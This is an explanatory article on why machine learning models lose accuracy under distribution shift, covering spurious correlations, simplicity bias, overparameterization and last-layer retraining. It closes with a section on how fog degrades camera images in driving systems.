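# Why machine learning models lose accuracy when conditions differ from their training data

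## Fitting a sample, fitting a distribution, and what can shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution that produced a model's training examples (the training distribution) and the distribution of the cases the model handles in use. It is a common reason why a model that scored well in development does worse in service, even though the model itself has not changed. An email filter may miss this year's spam because spammers have changed their wording since the developers collected the training examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones.

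### From examples to a model

A model of this kind is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input x, such as a camera image or a day's pressure readings, and predicts a label y, such as "pedestrian" or "rain". Training uses labeled examples to search for good parameter values.

A standard statement of the problem comes from Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. The set-up has a source that generates inputs independently from a distribution P(x), a "supervisor" that attaches labels according to P(y|x), and a learning machine that can compute a family of functions f(x,w), one for each setting w of the parameters. A loss L(y, f(x,w)) measures how wrong a prediction is. Ideally one would pick the w with the lowest expected loss over everything the source could ever produce:

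R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x,w)) dP(x,y)

Nobody knows P(x,y), so one minimizes the average loss over the n training examples instead:

R̂(w) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ,w))

This substitution is empirical risk minimization, or ordinary training. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it.

It works when the average over the sample lies close to the expected loss, and for yes-or-no classification Vapnik gives a bound on the difference. With probability 1 − η, and for every parameter setting at once,

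true error < training error + √( [h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η] / n )

where h, the VC-dimension, measures how flexible the family of functions is. A linear rule on ten inputs has h = 11. At 95% confidence the square root then comes to about 10 percentage points for 10,000 examples and about 1 point for a million. For large neural networks the formula usually gives numbers too loose to be of use, but the general lesson survives: with a fixed family of functions, more examples shrink the gap.

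All of this depends on the two distributions being what Vapnik calls "fixed but unknown". The theory deals with their being unknown but assumes that they are fixed. Hand (2006) writes in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that the classical approach intrinsically assumes future cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and he suspects that this assumption is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

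### What a held-out test set measures

In practice, developers measure the gap instead of bounding it. They split their labelled data at random, train on one part and compute accuracy on the other, which is a reliable way to measure it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) found little evidence that people substantially overfit a test set by checking their models against it repeatedly. It covered over one hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform, where entrants had repeatedly scored themselves on one held-out set and the organizers ranked them at the end on another, used only once.

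A random split draws the training and held-out data from the same source, so the held-out score estimates accuracy only under the training distribution. Two models can agree on every input that source produces, and so get identical test scores, yet disagree on every input it never produces. The score therefore gives no information about accuracy on data from a different source without an assumption about how the two sources are related.

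Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore solve the task using at least three rules: judge by shape, count white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by location. All three rules pass a held-out test from the same source, so such a test can't show which one the network learned. It had learned to use location. When the experimenters placed the objects without regard to category, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing.

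### Two failures called overfitting

People use "overfitting" for two different problems, and the difference decides what one should do about them.

In the strict sense, which Hand also uses, a model overfits when it follows the training sample so closely that it fails to capture the underlying distribution. It has fitted coincidences in the sample, such as three rainy days that all fell on a Tuesday. The mistake shows up when the model is tested on new examples from the same source, and a larger sample fixes it because coincidences average out.

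The looser sense covers a model that has fitted its training distribution well, including regularities that hold only there. Another million pictures from the same generator would have shown the same pattern in the stars' location and made the location rule look even safer. Hand treats this as a relative of overfitting and calls it "problem uncertainty", since the training distribution is one of many problems the user might face. Geirhos and colleagues argue that real datasets behave the same way, and that making them some orders of magnitude larger does not by itself remove misleading regularities.

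Suppose a model scores 99% on its training data, 92% on held-out data from the same source (its in-distribution accuracy) and 75% under new conditions (its out-of-distribution accuracy). The drop from 99% to 92% is a sampling gap of 7 points, and the drop from 92% to 75% is a shift gap of 17 points. Ten times as much data from the same source might bring training and in-distribution accuracy together at, say, 95%. Out-of-distribution accuracy could easily stay at 75%, and the shift gap would then grow to 20 points even though in-distribution accuracy, the usual measure, had improved.

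Some of the 17 points may be lost because the new cases are harder, rather than because of the mismatch. Training a second model on plenty of data from the new conditions can separate the two causes. If that model reaches only 80%, then 12 of the 17 points reflect harder cases and the other 5 reflect the difference between the two distributions. Matching the training data to the new conditions would not recover those 12 points with this kind of model.

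Hand's own data show a shift gap with the sampling gap removed. They cover 92,258 customers who took two-year personal loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997, with 17 predictor variables. Hand trained a simple linear rule and a more elaborate decision tree on every second customer among the first 5,000, then tested both on the customers in between and on every second customer after that, up to the 60,000th. No test customer had been in the training set. The tree began with the lower cost of errors, but its lead had faded by around the 40,000th customer. The bank cannot know for certain that a two-year loan has gone well until two years have passed, and by then it was dealing with roughly its 40,000th applicant. The tree would therefore have lost its advantage at about the time the bank could first have used it.

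### Covariate, label and concept shift

To describe what changed, it helps to split the joint distribution of inputs and labels into two factors. There are two equivalent ways of doing so:

P(x,y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

The left-hand version describes how often each input occurs and which label goes with it, while the right-hand version describes how often each label occurs and what cases with that label look like. Each standard type of shift changes some of these factors and leaves others unchanged.

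- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. A model predicts ice on a road from surface temperature and moisture. Its training data come from a mild winter and its users face a harsh one. Very cold, wet surfaces are now more frequent, but a surface at a given temperature and moisture is as likely to freeze as before.
- **Label shift:** P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. A classifier sorts roadside photographs into "fog" and "clear". Fog is more frequent in November than in July, but foggy photographs look the same in both months.
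- **Concept shift:** P(y|x) itself changes. In one decade share prices tend to rise after a cut in interest rates. In the next they tend to fall, because investors have come to read a cut as a sign of recession. The same input now goes with a different outcome.

Label shift can change the most probable label for an input even when each class looks the same as it did in training. Suppose a certain hazy photograph is ten times as likely to arise in fog as in clear weather. If fog covers 5% of the training photographs, Bayes' rule gives a 34% probability of fog for this picture. If fog covers 30% of the photographs in use, the probability rises to 81%, and the right answer changes from "clear" to "fog". If the new frequency is known, the shift is easy to correct by keeping the learned P(x|y) and replacing the old P(y) with the new one.

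Label shift therefore changes P(y|x) too, so defining concept shift as any change in P(y|x) would include label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this overlap by reserving the term "concept shift" for cases where both P(y|x) and P(x|y) change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes an extreme case, a yes-or-no task in which the probabilities of the two labels are swapped. Because the inputs are the same before and after the swap, a fixed model that does well on one version of the task must do badly on the other.

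The types of shift are harder to tell apart in real data than to define. A rising error rate like the one in Hand's loan data could come from riskier applicants, from the same sort of applicants behaving differently, or from both. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which deals with estimating label frequencies in unlabelled data, notes that in its setting no one can tell label shift and covariate shift apart using the data alone. A real shift also need not be purely one type. Covariate and label shift are popular assumptions partly because they are easy to compute with, as *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (2026) observes, but critics have found neither sufficient by itself for common tasks.

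Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable) in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), with sample surveys and designed experiments in mind. In 2009, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues collected work that had grown out of a 2006 workshop in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Their "dataset shift" is what most people now call distribution shift, and their term for label shift is "prior probability shift". Other authors call label shift "target shift". Hand uses "population drift" for any change in the population over time, while others use it as a synonym for covariate shift.

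### Why covariate shift does harm at all

In theory, covariate shift is harmless to a model that has learned P(y|x) correctly, because the shift changes how often each x occurs but not P(y|x). Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much. Setting passive smoking aside, it does not change the risk for a person with given habits, so a correct model of that risk stays correct.

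Hand says this kind of immunity requires that the inputs include everything that predicts the label and that the family of functions contain the true relationship. He considers it risky to assert confidently that both conditions hold.

When a model family does not contain the true relationship, a model that fits the training data well can be far off elsewhere. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line. With ample data, least squares gives y = x − 1/6. This line is never off by more than 0.17 within the training range, but at x = 3 it predicts 2.8 when the true value is 9. Shimodaira's remedy is to weight each training example by the ratio of its input's density in use to its density in training, so that the line fits best where it will be used. That helps if the training data include examples from that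 region, but here there are none near x = 3 to weight.

Shimodaira showed that when the model family contains the true relationship between inputs and outputs, the weights become unnecessary as the sample grows. For this case, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger, finite-sample result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They showed that, under certain regularity conditions, no method beats plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. They argue that today's very large models come close to containing the true relationship. That is debatable, and *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that misspecified models occur in practice.

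Even if one grants the condition, "optimal" does not mean "accurate". In the theorem of Ge and colleagues, the excess loss under the new conditions scales as

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and the new distribution. Fisher information measures how sharply data from a distribution pin down each parameter. The expression is large when the new cases depend heavily on parameters about which the training data carried little information.

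Suppose a toy regression has one coefficient for dry days and another for snowy days. If training and use have the same mix of weather, the trace equals 2, the number of coefficients. If 1% of training days are snowy but 50% of days in use are, the trace becomes 0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01, or about 50.5. The expected excess loss is then about 25 times as large, even though the model is correct, the method is optimal and P(y|x) is unchanged. Making up for it would take about 25 times as much data of the same kind. If no training days are snowy, I_S has no inverse. Every value of the snow coefficient then fits the training data equally well, so the model's predictions for snow depend on whatever value the training procedure left there. Real networks share parameters between conditions, so some of what they learn on dry days may carry over to snow, but how much has to be measured.

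### Features and representations

A network has to compute quantities such as "snow" or "shape" from pixels, layer by layer. The representation is the set of internal numbers that the network computes from an input and that its last layer uses to make the prediction. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write the model as f = ω ∘ Φ, where Φ extracts the representation and ω, the prediction head, turns it into an answer. To inspect a representation, researchers usually record the activations of the next-to-last layer.

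A feature is any property of the input that the model could use. A stable feature has the same relation to the label in training and in use. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but that relation does not hold elsewhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by dividing the input into two parts. P(feature | label) is the same in the training and use distributions for the stable part, and differs between them for the spurious part. The paper's example is a cow standing on sand, which models tend to label a camel because the camels in their training pictures stood in deserts. Whether a feature is spurious depends on which two distributions are compared, so the background is a good feature for a model that will only ever see cows in pastures and camels in deserts.

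The type of shift also depends on what counts as the input. In the stars-and-moons experiment, the whole picture determines the label in both distributions, because a star is labeled "star" wherever it appears. If the input is the whole picture, this is a covariate shift, since the new pictures combine shapes and locations in ways the network had never seen. But if the representation has kept location and discarded shape, the last layer's input is only a location. "Top right" has then gone from meaning "star" every time to meaning it half the time, which is a concept shift. Refitting the last layer cannot undo it, because the representation no longer contains the shape information needed to determine the label.

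## Why training relies on correlations that later break

In the stars-and-moons task, location and shape predicted the label equally well, so the training data gave no reason to choose one over the other. In other tasks, the spurious feature is often the better predictor on the training distribution. Ordinary training should then produce a model that uses it, because using it lowers the average loss.

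### When the spurious feature predicts better

Suppose a model must label objects yes or no, and both labels are equally common. An object's shape matches its label 75% of the time, both in training and in use. Its color matches the label 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in use. Among objects with the same label, color and shape vary independently.

With independent features, Bayes' rule adds up the evidence as log-odds. A feature that is right with probability q contributes log(q/(1 − q)) to the answer it points to. In training, the contributions are

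color: log(0.90/0.10) = log 9 ≈ 2.20

shape: log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 ≈ 1.10

When color and shape conflict, color outweighs shape by log 9 − log 3 = log 3, or odds of 3 to 1. The most accurate rule for the training distribution therefore uses color alone. It is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in use. A rule based on shape alone would be right 75% of the time in both, but empirical risk minimization does not select it because it is 15 points less accurate on the training distribution.

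Even with unlimited data of the same kind, a shift gap of 80 points would remain.

The shape does affect how confident the model is. When color and shape agree, the odds in training are 27 to 1 that the answer is right, so the model reports 96% confidence. In use, they agree in 30% of cases, and the answer is right in only a quarter of those, so high confidence here doesn't mean the answer is likely to be right.

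Additional stable features for each object could help. Two independent stable features at 75% would together contribute log 9 and exactly balance color, and three that agreed would outweigh it.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) created an example of this situation, called Colored MNIST, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that even perfect digit recognition would predict the label only 75% of the time. They colored each image red or green, making the color agree with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. A network trained on both training sets together scored 87.4% on its training data and 17.1% on the test set. A network trained on gray versions of the images scored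 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test set. Predicting from color alone would have scored about 85% in training, so the 87.4% probably includes some memorized labels.

The training data contained a hint that color might be unreliable, because its agreement with the label differed between the two training sets while shape's did not. Ordinary training loses this information by pooling the sets, but the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose uses it.

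Fully reversing the correlation is a harsh test, since a real correlation may just disappear. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a milder test with photographs of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats and measured AUROC, the chance that a random dog photograph gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph. Networks trained on these pictures scored 0.92 on new pictures with the same watermark split and 0.79 on pictures where half of each species carried the watermark. Networks trained with the even split from the start scored 0.89 on it. Using the watermark therefore raised AUROC by about 0.03 on the training distribution and lowered it by about 0.10 when the correlation disappeared.

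### When the stable feature would have been enough

Color is useful in Colored MNIST because a quarter of the labels are noise. In many real tasks, the stable feature is enough to predict the label without a spurious one. A cow's shape distinguishes it from a camel, so a rule based on shape is already perfect on the training distribution, and the argument from log-odds gives no reason to use the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why models use it anyway. They worked mainly with linear classifiers on tasks designed to be as easy as possible: the stable features determine the label completely, the spurious feature takes only two values in training, and the stable and spurious features are independent given the label.

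In the simplest such task, training should produce a model that doesn't use the spurious feature. Both features take the value +1 or −1. The stable feature always equals the label, while the spurious one matches it, say, 95% of the time. All four combinations occur, so the training examples sit at the corners of a square. The max-margin boundary, which stays as far as possible from the nearest examples, runs down the middle of the square and depends only on the stable feature. Gradient descent on the usual classification losses approaches that boundary if training continues forever. Nagarajan and colleagues found that models still use spurious features both because real data differ from this square in ways that matter and because real training is finite.

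**Geometric skew** comes from hard cases, such as the few cows that look rather like camels. The more pictures one collects, the more hard cases one finds. Most of the data shows cows on grass and camels on sand, so this majority will include some very hard cases, while the small minority with the "wrong" background probably won't.

Suppose the sign of the stable feature gives the class, the hardest majority examples lie at ±0.5, and the hardest minority examples lie at ±2. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. With the stable feature alone, the weight has to be 2, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the classifier also uses the background (±1), a weight of 0.8 on the stable feature and 0.6 on the background is enough:

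- hardest majority example: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1
- hardest minority example: 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 = 1

The length of the weight vector falls from 2 to 1, so training approaches this solution. It classifies every training example correctly, but it misclassifies a new hard case at 0.5 on the wrong background, which scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. A model using only the stable feature would have classified this case correctly.

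Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Their bounds depend on r, the length of the weights needed to separate the minority divided by the length needed to separate all the data, using only stable features in both cases. The weight on the spurious feature lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. At r = 0.04 it is at least 0.6, and as r approaches 1 it must shrink to zero. They also found in measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) that harder cases keep turning up as a dataset grows, but they don't prove this. They suspect that rare examples are the reason.

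**Statistical skew** arises because training stops before it has undone the weight it gave the spurious feature early on. In the square, where there is no geometric skew, all examples have roughly the same loss at the start of training. The first step therefore moves each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label on average, which is 1 for the stable feature and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the spurious one. Further training reduces the spurious feature's share of the score, but the gradients shrink as the examples become well classified, so the share falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. The share reached after 1,000 steps halves by step one million and halves again by step one trillion.

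To isolate this effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images. They added a spurious feature to both, which matched the label in one copy but not in the other. They duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by 10 to 1. Duplicates do not change the geometry of the data, so the max-margin boundary stays where it was. Even so, the networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

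The two skews almost fully explain why linear models rely on the spurious feature in these easy tasks, because the upper bounds show that the reliance disappears when neither skew is present. The paper stresses that deep networks on harder tasks can fail in other ways.

### Simple features and starved gradients

One of those ways involves complexity. In the tasks above, a straight boundary was enough for either feature, but backgrounds, colors and watermarks are often much simpler to detect than an animal's shape.

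Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A feature is simplest when a single threshold separates the classes, and more complex when the classes alternate in bands along it, because the boundary then needs several pieces. They trained networks on data with one threshold feature and many banded ones, each sufficient for perfect accuracy, then shuffled features among the test examples to see which ones the networks used. Shuffling the threshold feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the banded features at once changed nothing, even when there were 249 of them.

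The same happened with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a photograph of a car or truck underneath. Four standard architectures relied on the digit alone, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the photographs.

In another of their experiments, the threshold feature was right only 95% of the time and each banded feature was right 100% of the time, so the log-odds favored the banded features. Networks trained without the threshold feature learned the bands and scored 100%. Networks trained with it scored about 95% on new data, and dropped to chance when the experimenters shuffled the threshold feature. These networks had not learned the most accurate rule even for the distribution they were trained on, and a broad search over training settings did not change this.

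This evidence comes from artificial data because it is hard to say what counts as one feature in natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) made that criticism of the earlier work in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and gave a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

Gradient starvation is the usual explanation for why a simple feature, once learned, keeps a model from learning others. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018). Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. That quantity is about 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.01 once the model has used color to reach a probability of 99%. The example then contributes a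 fiftieth as much to learning any feature, including shape, even though its shape is as informative as before.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) proved that, for two coupled features in a linearized model of network training, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. In a small demonstration with points in a plane, they also showed that a network used both directions when a straight line could not separate the classes, but only one after a slight shift of the points made a straight line sufficient. Neither longer training, a different optimizer, nor several standard forms of regularization made the network use both directions again.

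If this is the mechanism, keeping the gradients from shrinking toward zero should let the model learn the second feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by penalizing large outputs, which keeps the model from becoming very confident about any example. Their main natural dataset was CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and the model had to predict hair color. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training pictures. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% on blond men, the worst group. With the penalty, average accuracy fell to 91.6% and worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%.

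The penalty raised test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 23.7% to 68.4%. The penalized network still learned color, and relied on it when the experimenters removed the digits, but it also learned shape, which fits the theory. The experimenters tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions, so a user without that access would probably get less than 68.4%.

Two papers from 2026 strengthen the case that networks learn spurious features before stable ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes nonlinear networks directly, whereas much of the earlier theory used linear or linearized ones, and tracks the errors on majority and minority examples separately. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that networks learn the spurious feature faster early in training, and its measurements show the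 same. The result holds only when the spurious feature is frequent in the data and stronger than the stable one.

The outcome also depends on how the network is trained. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates (bigger steps in gradient descent) consistently made networks rely less on spurious features, across a wide range of datasets and architectures. One of their datasets was the stars-and-moons task, altered so that location was misleading in 10% of the training pictures. Their explanation is that, with large steps, a network makes confident errors on the misleading pictures, and under cross-entropy confident errors produce the largest gradients. This can only work if the training data contain some exceptions, and the original task had none.

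### Large models and memorized exceptions

Exceptions help only if the model has to learn something general from them, and a large enough network can memorize them instead. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using CelebA and Waterbirds, which is now the standard test for spurious backgrounds. In Waterbirds, photographs of birds are pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, the bird matches its background in 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures. Of the 240 exceptions, 56 show waterbirds on land, the smallest group in the training set.

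Sagawa and colleagues gave rare groups extra weight, so that each group counted equally in the training loss, and then varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest network had an error of 25.6% in its worst group. As the networks got wider, their training error fell to zero and their average test error improved, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, with simpler models trained on top of a fixed network, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. Models large enough to fit all of it had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

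Without extra weight on the exceptions, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so the problem doesn't originate with model size. But reweighting fails in large models because they can fit the heavily weighted exceptions one by one and keep the background rule for everything else. A small model can't do this, so it has to find a rule that also works for the exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend toward whichever solution requires less memorization. On Waterbirds, a rule based on the background leaves 240 pictures to memorize, which is 5% of the data. A rule based on the bird leaves the pictures in which the model cannot reliably recognize the bird. If there are more than 240 of those, the background rule requires less memorization. Their simulations support this explanation. Larger models were less accurate on the worst group only when the majority group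 was large and the spurious feature was much less noisy than the stable one. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better even on the worst group.

Removing training data can therefore help. If most of the majority examples are removed, the background rule fails on a larger share of the remaining data. A large model trained on this remaining data, less than 5% of the original, did about as well on average and on the worst group as a small model trained on all the data.

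### Failure without any correlation

All of these mechanisms start from a feature that is correlated with the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that networks also fail without such a correlation. In their theoretical model, each input is a sum of core features, which determine the label, and background features, which are independent of it. A two-layer network trained on such data reaches almost zero loss on the training distribution but still fails when the background features change.

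Training relies on correlations that later break because of the network's units. A standard unit, called a ReLU, is active when its total input is positive, and it then outputs that input. Otherwise it outputs zero. An example can change a unit's weights only if the unit is active for that example. During training, many units become active mostly for one class.

Suppose a unit is active for 90% of cow pictures and 10% of camel pictures, and brightness averages 0.5 in both. The cow pictures raise the unit's weight on brightness in proportion to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the camel pictures lower it in proportion to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The weight increases overall, even though brightness carries no information about the animal. In a linear network, every picture counts in full, so the two effects are 0.5 each and cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks do not accumulate background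 features in this setting.

The contaminated unit works well as long as brightness stays in its usual range. At dusk, the lower brightness reduces the unit's total input. If the input falls below zero, the unit outputs nothing even when the cow's shape is perfectly visible, because the change in brightness, an irrelevant feature, has suppressed the response to shape, a relevant one.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether something like this happens in practice even when a network is given a good representation to learn. They used CLIP and similar models as teachers. CLIP is trained on a very large and varied set of captioned images and is unusually robust to distribution shift. For each teacher, they trained a new student network of the same architecture to reproduce the teacher's representation of every training image. The students nearly matched their teachers' in-distribution accuracy, but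 on shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they gained only about half of the teachers' robustness advantage over ordinary networks. They gained less on photographs from wildlife cameras and on DomainNet, a benchmark that mixes visual styles.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations can't explain the remaining gap between student and teacher, since any correlation between the representation and the label should hurt the accuracy of both equally. That argument seems to overlook that the student has to compute the representation from pixels, and the training images may contain shortcuts for that task too. If most cows stand on grass, then grass predicts whatever part of the teacher's representation encodes "cow".

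Training data can contain such a correlation even when none is apparent, as an experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues shows. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs so that most were bluish and a few greenish, regardless of species. When all the test pictures were greenish, a network lost at least 20 points of accuracy. They traced the loss to a correlation that no viewer would notice, between the label and a component of the difference between two color channels.

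The evidence for contamination in deep networks is also less direct than the theorem. It consists partly of heatmaps that mark which regions of an image influenced a prediction. Clark and colleagues found that five heatmap methods highlighted their watermark almost as strongly in networks trained without watermarks as in networks that had learned to use it. They did not test the method that Zhang and colleagues used, but their result is a reason to be cautious about heatmap evidence.

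The two explanations differ on how much balancing the training data would help. If the correlation causes the loss of accuracy, training on as many cows on sand as on grass should prevent most of it. Contamination would remain, because it occurs even when the background is independent of the label. It should matter most when the background falls outside its training range, as at night or in fog.

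### What the representation keeps

Waterbirds allows a partial check because experimenters can choose the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same network on four versions of the dataset, then tested each resulting model on birds with real backgrounds and on birds cut out and placed on plain gray.

| Background in the training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, real backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
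|---|---|---|
| Matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain gray | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The first three rows isolate the effect of the correlation. Raising the match from 50% to 95% lowers worst-group accuracy by 18 points, and removing the last exceptions lowers it by another 35. Most of this drop is not visible in average accuracy. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, 2025) reports an average of 97.2% on Waterbirds for ordinary training, but 62.3% in the worst group. The worst-group figure is 11 points below that of Kirichenko and colleagues, who generated their own version of the dataset, so single values for this benchmark should be interpreted with some caution.

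The bottom row shows a different kind of failure. The network trained on gray backgrounds could not learn a background correlation from the task, yet it lost 20 points when tested on real backgrounds and ended up about as accurate as the 95% network. This fits the view of Zhang and colleagues that a correlation isn't necessary for accuracy to drop, but it does not establish their mechanism. All four networks had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, where they may have learned associations between birds and backgrounds.

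The right-hand column helps show where in the network the stable feature gets lost. Refitting the last layer can help only if the representation still contains information about the bird and the last layer gives it too little weight. With the background removed, all four networks classified the birds about equally well, including the one whose training data contained no exceptions, so the representations evidently still contained that information.

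The ImageNet weights could be responsible here too, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test with networks that had not been pretrained on ImageNet. They used two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit on top as the spurious feature and a harder image below as the stable one. When the digit matched the label in every training image, accuracy was 0% on images whose two halves conflicted. The researchers then froze the network and fitted a new linear classifier to its representation, using data in which the two halves were unrelated. This classifier identified the lower half with high accuracy for two of the three image types. For the hardest type, cars and trucks, it did so only when the digit and label disagreed in at least 1% of the network's original training images.

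The finding qualifies the work of Shah and colleagues without contradicting it. They showed that the networks' outputs did not depend on the complex feature, but the representation still mostly encoded it.

Last-layer retraining adapts this test to repair the network. Researchers train a network in the ordinary way, freeze every layer except the last, and refit the last layer on a small held-out set in which the groups are equally represented. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this matched or beat the best methods of the time on standard benchmarks, with a tiny fraction of the computation. In Mehta's runs, it raised worst-group accuracy from 62.3% to 75.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 83.1% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. Mehta's networks started from a lower base on Waterbirds, so these figures are better evidence that retraining helps than of how much it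 can help.

By 2022, the evidence pointed to the last layer as the main source of the problem. Two papers from 2025 revised that view. One of them, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, compares networks trained on skewed and on clean data, and measures how much each layer contributes to the loss of accuracy on clean test data. It finds that layers throughout the network contribute. The early layers do so mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and the deep layers mostly by losing the stable one.

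*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible result by fitting classifiers to the representations of earlier layers. These classifiers often generalize better than one fitted to the layer just before the output. In many cases, an earlier layer did about as well without any data from the new distribution as the last layer did after retraining on such data. A likely reason is neural collapse, the tendency of trained networks to map all examples of a class to nearly the same point in the final representation, which removes most of what distinguished them. If refitting the last layer succeeds, some of the stable feature must have survived, but the network may have computed that feature even if refitting fails.

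Correcting a trained network's outputs still works on real data, within limits. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added a small correction to the outputs of trained networks, confined to the few directions in the representation where low-confidence errors were concentrated. The method used no information about which groups existed. On hospital records from intensive care, accuracy for the worst group rose by 6.1 points from 72.1%. On a registry of heart patients, where ordinary training already reached 93.3% in the worst group, it rose by 0.9 points.

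## Fog, rain, snow and darkness in camera-based driving

Bad weather makes camera-based driving systems less accurate in two ways. It removes information from the image, which makes the task harder for any model, and it changes how the remaining information looks. Only the second effect is a mismatch between training and use. The two effects are easiest to separate in fog, because a short equation describes how fog changes an image.

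### From the air to the pixel

Fog droplets scatter some of the light coming from a car ahead, so less of it reaches the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, which lays a pale veil over the car. The standard model combines both effects:

I = J · t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, I is the brightness the camera records, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the fraction of light that gets through. It falls as the distance d to the object increases, at a rate β that depends on how dense the fog is.

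Meteorologists commonly define the limit of visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%, which is about 100 meters for β = 0.03 per meter. At 50 meters, t = exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a dark car has brightness 0.2, the road around it 0.4 and the fog 0.8. The camera then records 0.67 for the car and 0.71 for the road. Both are much brighter than in clear air, but the difference between them has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.045. This is because the fog adds the same amount to both and lets only 22% of the light from each reach the camera.

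In an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels, the difference between car and road falls from 51 levels to 11. At 100 meters it is only two or three levels, which camera noise can easily hide.

At 50 meters, the picture still contains much of the information about the car. Someone who knew A and t could solve the equation for J and recover the clear picture, with about 4.5 times the noise. If a model misses this car, it may well be because the picture looks unlike its training data, so adding foggy pictures to that data could help. At 100 meters, the same correction would multiply the noise by 20, so training could recover much less.

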